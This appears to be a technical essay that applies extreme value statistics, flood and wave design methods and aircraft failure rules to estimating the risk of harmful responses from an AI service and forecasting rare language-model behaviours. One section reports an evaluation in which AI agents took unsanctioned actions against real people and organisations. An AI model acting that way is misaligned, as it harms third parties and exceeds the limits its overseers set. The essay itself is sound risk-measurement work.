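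The same distinction applies to the gamma mixture that reproduced the heavy tail of category C. If every response above the threshold has its own decay rate, the harmful responses are independent, and C's expected count of 0.67 means a 49% chance of at least one. If a single rate, drawn from the same gamma distribution, applies to the whole deployment, the expected count is still 0.67 but the chance of at least one is 16%. The tail formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the marginal tail risk.

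### When one event causes others

The expected count stays the same only if each trial's overall probability stays the same. Events that cause further events raise those probabilities. *Return Periods of Extreme Events in the Changing Climate* (Pandey and Mercier, 2023) studies a process in which the rate of extreme events grows with the number that have already occurred. In one example, the basic rate rises from 0.02 to 0.04 a year over 80 years. The expected count over that period is 2.4 if past events have no effect, and 4.64 if each event raises the rate at every later time by half of the basic rate at that time.

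The time to the first event has the same distribution in both versions, because no earlier event has changed the rate. The chance of at least one event in the 80 years is therefore 91% with or without the feedback. The design-life risk stays the same while the expected count nearly doubles, which is the reverse of the fault example.

Both kinds of dependence are plausible for an AI service. A fault could affect many requests at once, and a harmful response could lead other users to copy the request that produced it. The two would be hard to tell apart from records of clustered events, but the remedies differ. Developers would have to find and repair a fault, while fast detection might be enough to stop the copying.

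### Bad seasons

A condition may persist through a season and then change. In their work on clustered floods, Towe and colleagues give two formulas for the probability that the annual maximum stays below a level. If the covariate changes with every observation, the probability is exp(−E[L]), where L is now the expected number of exceedances of that level in a year under a given condition. If the covariate stays the same all year, the probability is E[exp(−L)]. The formulas differ only in whether they average over conditions before or after taking the exponential.

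The choice of formula can change a return period considerably. Suppose that one year in a hundred is so wet that it brings five floods on average, and that other years bring none. The expected number of floods is then 0.05 a year. The formula for a constantly changing covariate gives a 4.9% yearly chance of a flood, or a return period of about 20 years. The formula for a persistent covariate gives 1%, or about 100 years. Both formulas imply an average of five floods per century, but with a persistent covariate they would usually come in the same year.

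Towe and colleagues want a short-term risk ratio published alongside the return period. It is the probability of exceeding a level in the rest of the season, given the largest value so far, divided by the same probability without that information. The calculation uses Bayes' rule to give each possible condition a new weight, proportional to its old weight times the likelihood of the observed maximum under that condition. A severe early flood shifts the weights towards conditions that produce severe floods, so the ratio rises above one.

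Towe and colleagues apply this to the river Harbourne in Devon. Its 20-year record was too short to show differences between years, so they estimated the yearly conditions from five neighbouring gauges with records from 1958 to 2013. These conditions also helped to explain the floods on the Harbourne. After a 10-year event in December, a 100-year event in the rest of the season is three times as likely as usual, and after a 1,000-year event it is six times as likely. The paper converts these ratios into odds of 1:33 and 1:17, apparently by multiplying them by the full year's probability of 1%. With only four fifths of the season left, the figures would be nearer 1 in 42 and 1 in 21.

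The shared conditions seem to last only one season. Their estimates showed no correlation from one year to the next and no clear relation to the North Atlantic Oscillation, an atmospheric pressure pattern that influences British winters. A bad December is therefore a reason for caution for the rest of the season, but under the model it is no reason to expect another bad winter.

### Whether clustering matters for rare events

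Dell'Aira and colleagues measure clustering through the number of exceedances per year. In a Poisson process, the variance V of this number equals its mean λ. To allow for other cases, they write

V = λ + ψλ²,

where ψ is positive if events cluster and negative if they are unusually evenly spaced. Floods in arid regions tend to cluster because wet and dry years alternate, while controlled releases can space out the moderate floods on a regulated river. The probability of at least one event in a year is then

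1 − (1 + ψλ)^(−1/ψ).

For positive ψ, this is the shared-rate formula with a gamma-distributed rate, and ψ is the rate's variance divided by the square of its mean.

When events average one a year, the Poisson model gives a 63% chance of at least one in a given year. If clustering makes the variance 1.8 times the mean, the chance is 52%. If regular spacing makes the variance two thirds of the mean, it is 70%. At one event per century, all three give about 1%. Dell'Aira and colleagues conclude that dispersion matters mainly for frequent events.

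The fault example behaves the same way as the harm level rises. When the level is high enough to cut the expected count to a tenth of its original value, the fault still causes every harmful response, but a faulty deployment produces only 0.71 of them on average. The risk is then 5.1%, compared with 6.9% for independent responses. Another tenfold reduction in the expected count makes the two risks almost equal, because even a faulty deployment then rarely produces more than one harmful response.

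This convergence, as Dell'Aira and colleagues derive it, assumes that each event has the same chance of passing a higher level, however many events occur that year. The parameter ψ then stays constant as the level rises. (They also state that the ratio V/λ stays constant, but by their formula it falls towards one.) If the shared condition makes events more severe as well as more numerous, ψ can grow with the level, and clustering can persist among the rarest events.

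A simulation by Towe and colleagues shows how much one extreme event can raise the chance of another in the same season. They let the covariate shift the location of the distribution and considered a season in which a 100-year event had occurred 40% of the way through. With a shape parameter of −0.2, the risk ratio increased with the level, and a 50-year event became about as likely as a 2-year event normally is. This shape gives the distribution an upper limit that depends on the covariate, so only unusually bad seasons can produce the highest values. With a shape parameter of 0.2, any season can produce them, and the ratio was much smaller.

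For a service with a stated harm level, the gap between the expected count of harmful responses and the design-life risk depends on how many harmful responses are expected when the shared condition is at its worst. The two are nearly equal if that number is far below one, but they can differ greatly if it is several, even when the average over all conditions is small.

### Clustered actions in an AI test

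A test of AI agents shows how much clustering can make the two measures differ. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from a cyber evaluation in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (AISI, 2026). That is an average of 0.156 actions per run, with at least one action in 8% of runs. If the actions had occurred independently and with equal probability in each run, about 14% of runs, or 17 to 18, would have contained at least one. The chance that 19 such actions would fall in 10 or fewer runs is below one in ten million.

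However, the runs covered seven different models, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026), and 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model. The runs also covered two different challenges, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. A model's tendency to act is a condition that all its runs share, so mixing models produces clustering even if each model's actions are independent.

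The mix of models probably explains only a small part of the clustering. AlgeriaTech (2026), a news site, reports 43 runs for the model with 17 actions and 35 for the model with 2. If these figures are right and actions occurred independently within each model, we would expect about 16 affected runs, well above the 10 observed. The rest of the gap could come from differences between the challenges, or from one action leading to another within a run. The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

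The average of 0.156 actions per run would be right for estimating the total number of actions in a longer series of similar runs. The 8% is the right figure for the chance that a run contains any action, because calculating that chance from the average, as if actions occurred independently, would overstate it by three quarters.

### Parameter error as a shared condition

An error in a parameter affects every request. An unknown parameter therefore affects the design-life risk exactly as an unobserved fault does, and the shared-rate formula applies to it.

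Bayesian statistics describes the uncertainty with a posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each set of parameters θ given the data. The predictive probability of exceeding a level is the exceedance probability averaged over this distribution. Suppose the developers in the running example know everything except the shape of category C, which they consider equally likely to be 0.05, 0.25 or 0.45. The standard deviation of these values is 0.16, about the standard error that 60 responses above the threshold would give.

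| Shape of C | Chance that an excess passes 20 | Chance that an excess passes 100 | Expected count for the whole service | Design-life risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.0067 | 0.00003 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 0.45 | 0.0226 | 0.0009 | 2.31 | 90% |
| Average | 0.0099 | 0.0003 | 1.03 | 49% |

At the harm level, 20 above the threshold, the predictive probability for category C is 1.5 times the probability at the middle shape. At 100 above the threshold, it is ten times the probability at the middle shape, and nearly all of it comes from the shape of 0.45. As in the binned wave models, errors in the shape do not cancel, because they can lower the probability only to zero but can raise it many times over.

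Uncertainty about the shape raises the expected count from 0.71 to 1.03 but lowers the design-life risk from 51% to 49%. Compared with the middle shape, the heavy shape adds 1.60 to the count, and the light shape subtracts only 0.64. For the design-life risk, the heavy shape adds 39 percentage points and the light shape subtracts 44. The risk was already 51% and can't go above 100%, so most of the additional harmful responses under the heavy shape occur in deployments that would have had one anyway.

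This would not happen in a short deployment. For 500,000 requests, the design-life risk is 0.4%, 3.5% or 10.9%, depending on the shape parameter, and the average is 4.9%. Uncertainty about the shape therefore raises the risk by about 40%, from 3.5% to 4.9%. It raises the expected count by only slightly more, because a deployment this short is unlikely to produce two harmful responses.

The average risk of 4.9% per deployment can't be combined across successive deployments as if they were independent. If the developers release twenty versions of 500,000 requests each, the formula for independent trials gives a total risk of 64%. But all twenty versions have the same unknown shape, so one has to calculate the total risk for each shape and then average the results. This gives 49%, the same as for one deployment of ten million requests. Each version that ends without a harmful response also makes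 the heavy shape less plausible, which lowers the predictive risk of the next version even if nobody changes the system.

### Predictive return levels

Return levels have a predictive version too. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2016), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, define the N-year predictive return level z as the solution of

E[F(z; θ)^n] = 1 − 1/N,

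where F is the distribution of a single observation, n is the number of observations a year, and the mean is over the posterior distribution of θ. They also define a predictive distribution for the highest value in N years, whose probability of staying below z is E[F(z; θ)^(nN)]. The power comes before the averaging in both formulas because all the observations share the same parameters.

When the parameters are known, the N-year maximum exceeds the N-year return level with probability 63%, so the return level is lower than the median of the maximum. When the parameters are uncertain, the order can reverse. In wave data from the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico, Northrop and colleagues found that the two were close for 100 years, but that the predictive return levels for 1,000 and 10,000 years were much higher than the medians.

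The running example shows a mild version of this. With a shape of 0.25, one response in ten million exceeds a severity of 28.1. Averaging the exceedance probabilities over the three shapes raises this level to 30.3, the predictive level. Ten million requests produce one expected exceedance of either level, but the chance of at least one is 63% for 28.1 with the shape known and 48% for 30.3 with the shape uncertain. A designer who assumed the usual 63% for the predictive level would overestimate the chance of an exceedance.

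One can also calculate a return level for each plausible set of parameters and average the levels. Tendijck and colleagues compare this average with the predictive level, which is the level taken from the averaged distribution. Earlier work that they cite found that the predictive level can be much higher for samples typical of ocean data. It can also be lower. For the level exceeded by one response in ten million, the three shapes give 24.3, 28.1 and 40.9, which average 31.1, slightly above the predictive level of 30.3. For one in a billion, the average is 134 and the predictive level is 178.

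The predictive level is the one that a future response exceeds with the stated probability, given everything the developers know. The average of the levels estimates the unknown true level, and the probability of exceeding it can be quite different from the stated one. At a severity of 134, the predictive probability is about two in a billion.

### One number or an interval

Statisticians can average the risk over the uncertain parameters, or they can give a best estimate with an interval. For the deployment of 500,000 requests, the choice could determine whether the service passes a limit of 5%. The best estimate, which uses the middle value of the shape parameter, is 3.5%. The average is 4.9%, and the plausible range is 0.4% to 10.9%. The service passes on the best estimate and narrowly on the average, but fails if the top of the range has to meet the limit.

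The main argument for averaging is that an estimate that ignores parameter error makes the future look too predictable. Northrop and colleagues tested this by simulating 50-year records and forecasting the maximum of a future period. When the forecasts used only the maximum likelihood estimate, too many of the later maxima fell in the top and bottom tenths of the forecast distribution. Predictive forecasts, which average over the parameters, were much closer to the right frequencies. An interval around the best estimate would show the uncertainty but would not correct the forecast.

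Averaging also fits decisions in which losses add up. If every harmful response causes the same loss, the expected total loss is that loss times the expected count. The developers should then use 1.03 for the full ten million requests, because 0.71 leaves out nearly a third of the expected loss. The width of the interval does not affect this calculation any further.

The objection to averaging is that the result can depend mostly on parameter values that the data barely constrain. Northrop and colleagues found this with 315 storm peaks from 105 years in the Gulf of Mexico. When they used only the highest quarter of the storms, the predictive median for the 10,000-year maximum significant wave height was 56.7 metres, while the highest ocean measurement they cite is 20.63 metres. With the highest 5% of the storms, the posterior probability of a shape parameter above 1, for which the mean excess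 is infinite, was still about 5%.

An interval does not solve this problem, since the confidence intervals for the same data were also unrealistically wide. Northrop and colleagues recommend adding information, for example from other locations or from physical limits on wave height. This information enters through the prior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are before the data are seen. The data then have less influence far out in the tail. In the running example, lowering the heavy shape's weight from a third to a tenth, and giving the light shape a tenth as well, reduces the increase at an excess of 100 from tenfold to less than fourfold. It would be hard to tell from sixty responses which weights are right.

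A single average also doesn't show what further testing could achieve. A service with a known design-life risk of 49% has the same predictive risk as one whose risk could be 7%, 51% or 90%. More testing would change nothing for the first service, but it could show that the second service's risk is tolerable or too high for release. After the oversampling of category C described earlier, averaging over the remaining uncertainty in its shape would raise C's risk at the harm level by only about 1.5%, so the dispute would hardly matter.

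Tendijck and colleagues ask what a "best estimate" of a return level should mean, since low bias, low variance and caution are different aims. They suggest judging an estimate by the expected cost of the decisions based on it. This criterion favours averaging for the decision, provided the quantity averaged is the one that determines the cost, whether that is the design-life risk or the expected count.

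The interval is more useful for choosing whether to decide now or test more first. A rule that requires its upper end to meet the limit gives developers a reason to test more, because testing usually narrows the interval. A limit on predictive design-life risk also encourages testing when the risk is small, but can discourage it when the risk is high. In the full deployment, for example, the service looks slightly safer when the shape of category C is unknown than when it is known to be 0.25.

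## Average risk and worst-condition risk

Averaging over an unknown parameter makes sense because only one value is true and nobody knows which. But conditions such as wave directions or types of request all occur, are usually distinguishable, and may expose different people to harm. A limit on risk can therefore apply to the average over the conditions or to each condition separately.

The worst-condition risk is the largest conditional tail risk over the covariate values considered:

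r_max(z) = the maximum of r(z, x) over all x.

The marginal risk is an average of the risks under each condition, so it can't exceed the largest of them, r_max, under any mix of conditions. It equals r_max when every observation comes from the worst condition. A limit on the marginal risk therefore holds under every mix only if r_max is also within that limit.

In the AI example, the worst-condition risk at the harm level is category C's risk of one in 15,000 per request, about 940 times the marginal risk of one in 14 million. The ratio is C's share of the risk divided by its share of the traffic, or 94% divided by 0.1%. A condition can be far riskier than average only if it is rare, because no condition can account for more than 100% of the risk. A condition with 10% of the traffic, for example, can be at most ten times as risky as the average.

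### The worst year

Rootzén and Katz apply the same idea to time. Their Minimax Design Life Level is the highest yearly effective return level over the design life, so the probability of exceedance stays at or below the chosen value in every year. In their dike example, keeping that probability at or below 0.1% in each year from 2015 to 2064 requires a height of 12.0 metres, compared with 11.0 metres in the climate of 2015.

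A 12.0-metre dike has a 3.8% chance of at least one flood over the fifty years. The chance would be 4.9% if the risk were at the 0.1% limit every year, but it is below the limit in the earlier years.

The Design Life Level limits the total risk over the period instead of the risk in each year, and it can differ greatly from the minimax level when the risk is concentrated in a few years. For the warm winters at Fort Collins, the level with a 10% risk over 80 years is 24°F, while the level with a yearly limit of 0.2% is 40°F. The yearly limit is stricter here, even though 0.2% every year would add up to a 15% risk over 80 years, because much of the risk at 24°F comes at the end of the period. At Manjimup, where extreme rainfall is decreasing, the risk is highest in the first year. A yearly limit of 0.1% gives 125 mm there, close to the 121 mm for a 5% risk over fifty years.

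### Wave directions

Storms are rarely equally severe from all directions, and an offshore platform may not be equally strong on all sides. Engineers therefore often use a separate design wave height for each of eight 45° sectors, as well as an omnidirectional height for storms from any direction. The omnidirectional 100-year height is a marginal return level, with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, counting waves from all directions.

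If each side of the platform is designed for its own sector's 100-year height and the eight sectors are independent, the yearly chance that waves exceed the design height in at least one sector is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. That is about once in 13 years. To keep the total at 1%, each sector's yearly probability has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/8), or 0.126%, so each side has to be designed for roughly its sector's 800-year height.

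Forristall (2004), in *On the Use of Directional Wave Criteria*, used simple examples to show that common methods gave less protection than omnidirectional design. For consistency, the probabilities of no exceedance in the separate sectors have to multiply to the omnidirectional probability. With return periods T₁ to T₈ for the sectors and T for the whole platform, this means

(1 − 1/T₁)·(1 − 1/T₂)·…·(1 − 1/T₈) = 1 − 1/T,

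or approximately 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/T₈ = 1/T.

Engineers had often scaled all the sector heights up until the highest one equalled the omnidirectional height. Jonathan and Ewans (2007), in *The effect of directionality on extreme wave design criteria*, agree with Forristall that this scaling is not enough. The omnidirectional height gives a 1% risk only if it is used in every sector. If the worst sector uses it and the others use lower heights, the total risk exceeds 1%. According to Feld, Jonathan and Randell (2019), in *On the Estimation and Application of Directional Design Criteria*, such scaling typically results in one exceedance every 20 to 50 years.

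They illustrate the consistent choices with four sectors and an omnidirectional 100-year height of 14 metres. The table gives yearly probabilities of exceedance.

| Design heights | North | East | South | West | Any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sector's own 100-year height | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/25 |
| 14 metres in every sector | 1/1,200 | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/400 | 1/100 |
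| Equal probability in every sector | 1/400 | 1/400 | 1/400 | 1/400 | 1/100 |

If every sector has the same probability, the height can be lower in the north and east but must exceed 14 metres in the south. Infinitely many other combinations give the same total of 1/100. A designer can choose the cheapest, but lowering the height below 14 metres in one sector requires raising it above 14 metres in another.

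Feld and colleagues find that using the 800-year height in each of eight sectors is rarely the best solution, because it usually raises the height in the worst sector considerably. They propose starting from the omnidirectional height everywhere and raising only the worst sector by a small amount. If that sector's return period is then 400 years, its annual risk is 1/400. Subtracting this from the allowed 1/100 leaves 3/400 for the other seven sectors to share, which gives each a 933-year height. If one of these heights is above the worst sector's, the engineer lowers it to match and divides the remaining risk among the other sectors.

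They also point out that a detailed analysis of structural collapse avoids this division, because engineers can calculate the probability of failure from each direction and then combine the results.

The formula assumes independent sectors, but a storm can turn and raise high waves in several of them. If every storm were equally severe in all eight sectors, designing for each sector's 100-year height would keep the total risk at 1%. Real cases lie between these extremes. Feld and colleagues simulated storms for the Norwegian Sea, the central North Sea and a site off Brazil. Including each storm's effect outside its main sector raised the 100-year sector heights by up to 12%, but by at most 3% in the two most severe sectors. Treating sectors as independent therefore errs on the safe side, though probably only slightly in the most severe sectors, which matter most.

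Design standards disagree on this. Feld and colleagues report that the three main standards for ocean conditions accept Forristall's condition, but one of them, API RP 2MET, also provides directional factors that are all below one, which can't satisfy it. The Norwegian standard NORSOK N-003 effectively halves the number of sectors, so with twelve sectors it uses a 600-year height for each. If the sectors are independent, the total annual probability of exceedance is at least 2%, when the target is 1%.

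### Hidden failures in aircraft

Aviation regulators limit both the average risk and the risk under particular conditions. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so the text sets a target for new designs of at most one per ten million hours from all system failures together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how to divide this target among individual failures. If an aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours. Splitting a 1% annual risk equally among eight wave directions is the same kind of division.

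The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since September 2024, requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that none result from a single failure. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, translates "extremely improbable" into an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and would allow a calculated value up to three times as high. This probability is a fleet average, the number of occurrences expected over the operating life of all airplanes of the type divided by their total flight hours.

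A fleet's average risk can meet a safety limit even when the risk on some flights is far above it. Suppose a backup valve has failed unnoticed on one flight in 100,000, and the main valve fails once in 10,000 hours. The average probability of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. On a flight where the backup valve has already failed, it is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 100,000 times as high.

Regulators call the risk on such a flight a specific risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a standard criterion for specific risks in 2014 and adopted one in January 2020. The FAA rule is now very similar. It applies to catastrophic failure conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

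- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- given any single hidden failure, the remaining average probability of catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is "remote", which the guidance puts on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1,000.

The European wording, which the training firm Sofema Aviation Services reproduces, refers to a hidden failure "on a given flight" and has the same 1/1,000 limit.

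The valve design is unacceptable because its specific risk of 10⁻⁴ is too high. A design with a hidden failure on one flight in 100 and an active failure once in ten million hours has the same average risk of 10⁻⁹. Its specific risk of 10⁻⁷ is acceptable, but it exceeds the 1/1,000 limit because too many of its flights are one failure away from disaster. The limits on hidden failures can't replace the fleet average, since a design exactly at both limits would have an average risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high.

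Under these numbers, a flight with a hidden failure can be 10,000 times as risky as the limit on the average, so each flight is protected much less than the fleet. However, the rule also requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or otherwise to minimise how long they stay hidden. The FAA waives this requirement if the system meets the average limits even when the hidden failure is assumed to be present. This exemption, which EASA does not have, is a worst-condition test because it sets the probability of the bad condition to one.

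The FAA first proposed a limit of 1/1,000 for almost every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if several further failures had to happen before any harm occurred. The FAA kept the limit in the rule only for the two-failure combinations and moved the broader version to its guidance.

### Withdrawing one category

The developers of the AI service can refuse all requests in category C, which is equivalent to eliminating a hidden failure. The next table compares this with withdrawing A or B, assuming the other traffic stays the same over the deployment period.

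| Category withdrawn | Share of traffic lost | Expected harmful responses left | Design-life risk | Requests refused per harmful response avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.71 | 51% | – |
| A | 90% | 0.71 | 51% | 4.9 trillion |
| B | 9.9% | 0.67 | 49% | 22 million |
| C | 0.1% | 0.045 | 4.4% | 15,000 |

Refusing one request in a thousand reduces the expected count by a factor of 16. This reduction cannot be inferred from the marginal risk alone. If every request had the same risk of one in 14 million, the marginal risk and the expected count would be the same as they are now, but refusing 0.1% of requests would prevent only 0.1% of the harm.

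The table assumes that the developers can recognise every request in C. A filter that missed one in ten would leave an expected count of 0.11 and a design-life risk of about 11%. Users might also rephrase their requests until the filter let them through.

### Trade-offs and protection

The argument for limiting the average assumes that a harmful response is equally bad in any category, so the total is what matters, and developers should reduce it where they lose the least by doing so. Suppose the limit is five harmful responses per billion requests. Without C, the service averages 4.5 per billion and meets the limit. If the same limit applied to each category, the developers would also have to withdraw B, whose risk is 45 per billion, and so refuse 990,000 requests to prevent an expected 0.045 harmful responses.

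Per-condition limits can also forbid rare uses that do more good than harm. Category C might consist of questions from emergency doctors about poisons. If the answers prevented one comparable injury per 1,000 requests, they would prevent about 15 injuries for every one they caused. The developers could keep C under an average limit of one harmful response in ten million requests, but not if the same limit applied to each category, because C's risk is about 670 times that limit.

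But a system can meet a limit on average risk just by receiving more low-risk traffic. If traffic in A doubled, the marginal risk would fall by 47%, although the expected number of harmful responses would stay the same and nobody would be safer. A person who sends 100 requests in C has a 0.7% chance of receiving a harmful response, but calculating that chance from the marginal risk would give 0.0007%.

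This objection is strongest when the harm falls on the people who make requests in the dangerous category, just as a hidden failure endangers the passengers on that flight. If a harmful response instead helps a user attack someone else, the category of the request makes no difference to the victim, so the total number of harmful responses is a better measure of the risk to potential victims.

A limit on the risk in each condition still holds when the mix of conditions changes, even if an adversary chooses the mix. In the example, an attacker who sent 45,000 requests in C would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful response, while adding less than half a percent to the traffic. If no category had a risk above one in ten million, the attacker would need about 30 million requests for the same chance. This protection covers only the categories the developers have assessed. An attacker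 may find a kind of request outside them, which is one reason some measures for language models take the maximum over individual queries.

Developers who expect the mix to change only within bounds could apply the risk limit to the worst plausible mix. If C never exceeds 1% of the traffic, the marginal risk stays at or below about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the worst-condition risk. The developers would then need to justify the 1% ceiling. Past traffic might justify it for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker would send, so the developers would have to enforce the ceiling.

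### How finely to divide the conditions

Like any conditional risk, the worst-condition risk depends on which conditions the analyst distinguishes. Splitting a category into smaller ones can raise this risk but not lower it, because some part is at least as risky as the whole.

Suppose C's heavy tail comes from the gamma mixture of exponential tails described earlier, and each request in C has its own decay rate but the same 1% chance of passing the threshold of 10. The developers could then obtain very different worst-condition risks for the same service.

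| Division of the traffic | Worst-condition risk per request |
|---|---|
| A single category | 1 in 14 million |
| A, and B merged with C | 1 in 1.4 million |
| A, B and C | 1 in 15,000 |
| C also divided at a decay rate of one seventh | 1 in 770 |
| C divided ever more finely | approaches 1 in 100 |

A developer who wanted to pass a per-condition limit could reduce the reported maximum 94-fold by merging C with B. If a regulator kept splitting conditions into narrower categories, they would eventually find one whose risk exceeded almost any limit.

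Finer division has the opposite effect when the limit applies to each category's total contribution. The yearly exceedance probability for a wave direction is such a total, because it depends on how many storms come from that direction as well as how severe they are. If each independent sector may have a 1% yearly probability of exceedance, the overall probability is 3.9% with four sectors, 7.7% with eight and 14.9% with sixteen. If each category of the AI service could cause at most 0.1 expected harmful responses, C would fail with 0.67, but splitting it into seven equal parts would let every part pass. An aircraft manufacturer could gain in the same way by listing one failure condition as ten. Forristall's condition prevents this by fixing the total before dividing it.

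Whoever sets a per-condition limit should therefore also fix the categories, preferably before anyone sees the risk estimates. The service should at least be able to recognise the categories when a request arrives. For example, dividing C by decay rate would be useless to a filter that couldn't tell the rates apart. A finer division may still be worth making if it separates groups of people who would bear very different risks.

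Finer division also leaves fewer data for each category, a problem that Jones and colleagues note for wave sectors. Taking the maximum across categories makes this problem worse, because it tends to select a category whose estimate is too high by chance. If twenty categories are equally risky and each produces an average of one harmful response per test, there is an 81% chance that at least one category will produce three or more in a given test, and so appear at least three times as risky as it is.

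A limit on each category also requires much more testing. To show by direct counting, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below one in ten million, developers need about 30 million requests without a harmful response. One such test on representative traffic is enough for a limit on the average risk, but separate limits on twenty categories would require twenty tests, or 600 million requests. Extrapolating from less severe responses would reduce this number, but the results would then depend on the estimated shape of the tail in every category, including rare ones with little data.

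## Aggregate risk measures for language models

The finest division of an AI service's traffic treats every query as its own category. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025; not the Jones of the offshore studies) call the probability that a given query produces the behaviour of interest that query's elicitation probability. This probability is a conditional tail risk with the exact query as the covariate.

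A test that takes one response per query can miss low elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues sent 313 openly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With random sampling and 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

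In the running example, category C's risk of one in 15,000 could mean that every request in C has that elicitation probability, or that one request in 15,000 always produces a harmful response and the others never do. The expected number of harmful responses is the same in both cases, but sending the same request again increases the chance of harm only in the first.

### Three measures

Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of query x, and let x₁ to xₙ be the n queries in a deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries come independently from one distribution, and they define three measures.

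The worst-query risk is the maximum of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ). It corresponds to worst-condition risk, except that the maximum covers only the queries that users happen to send, so it tends to grow with n. It doesn't account for the severity of the harm. If mild insults and instructions for a weapon both count as the behaviour, a query that produces a mild insult half the time has a higher p(x) than one that produces the instructions once in a thousand attempts.

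The behaviour frequency is the proportion of queries whose elicitation probability is above a cut-off τ:

P[p(x) > τ].

This is a marginal exceedance probability, with the elicitation probability in place of wave height or severity. Despite its name, it differs from the proportion of responses that show the behaviour, which is the mean of p(x), the marginal tail risk.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one occurrence when the model gives one response to each query:

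1 − [1 − p(x₁)]·[1 − p(x₂)]·…·[1 − p(xₙ)].

This is design-life risk with queries as the trials.

The next table shows how the measures differ by comparing three deployments of a million queries with the same mean elicitation probability. One is the earlier example from Angell and colleagues, in which each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

| Elicitation probabilities | Expected count | Average aggregate risk | Typical worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 0.5 |
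|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million for every query | 1 | 63% | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1% for one query in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100% for one query in a million, otherwise 0 | 1 | 63% | 1 | One in a million |

The average aggregate risk is the same because the queries are drawn independently and each factor 1 − p(xᵢ) has mean 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the mean elicitation probability. The mean of the product is therefore (1 − p̄)ⁿ, which depends on the distribution only through p̄. In the third deployment, the aggregate risk for a particular set of queries is 100% if the set includes the dangerous query and 0% otherwise.

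The developers can learn more about their options from the other two measures. They could remove all the risk in the third deployment by blocking one kind of query, if they could find it, but filtering queries would not help in the first, because every query there is equally risky.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

An evaluation may contain 1,000 queries and a deployment billions, so the highest elicitation probabilities in the deployment lie far beyond those in the evaluation. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is a return level, with a return period of n queries. Jones and colleagues estimate it by converting each elicitation probability into a score,

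ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p and has no upper limit. They assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the proportion of queries above ψ is a straight line aψ + b with negative slope. This is an exponential tail, or a generalized Pareto tail with its shape fixed at 0. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting aψ + b equal to log(1/n) gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

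Under this model, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by 6/8, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about one in 2,400 for 100,000. If one query in 100 had a probability above 10⁻⁷·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 6,900.

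The same fitted line gives all three measures. Q(n) forecasts the worst-query risk. The behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals the cut-off. For the aggregate risk, one draws n elicitation probabilities at random, using the evaluation data for common values and the fitted line for rarer ones, and puts them into the product formula.

Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee a shape of 0. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's error on held-out data to the amount of training, and by how well it fits. Under this assumption, the forecast always approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, which implies that for any behaviour and any model, some query will eventually elicit the behaviour almost every time.

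### Tests on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries from a single instruction. The researchers divided these queries into small evaluation sets and larger simulated deployments. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all from 2024.

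Most of the tests saved computation by using the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating responses. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its tail. The next table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

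| Measure | Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Error using the ten highest scores | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.84 to 0.76 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

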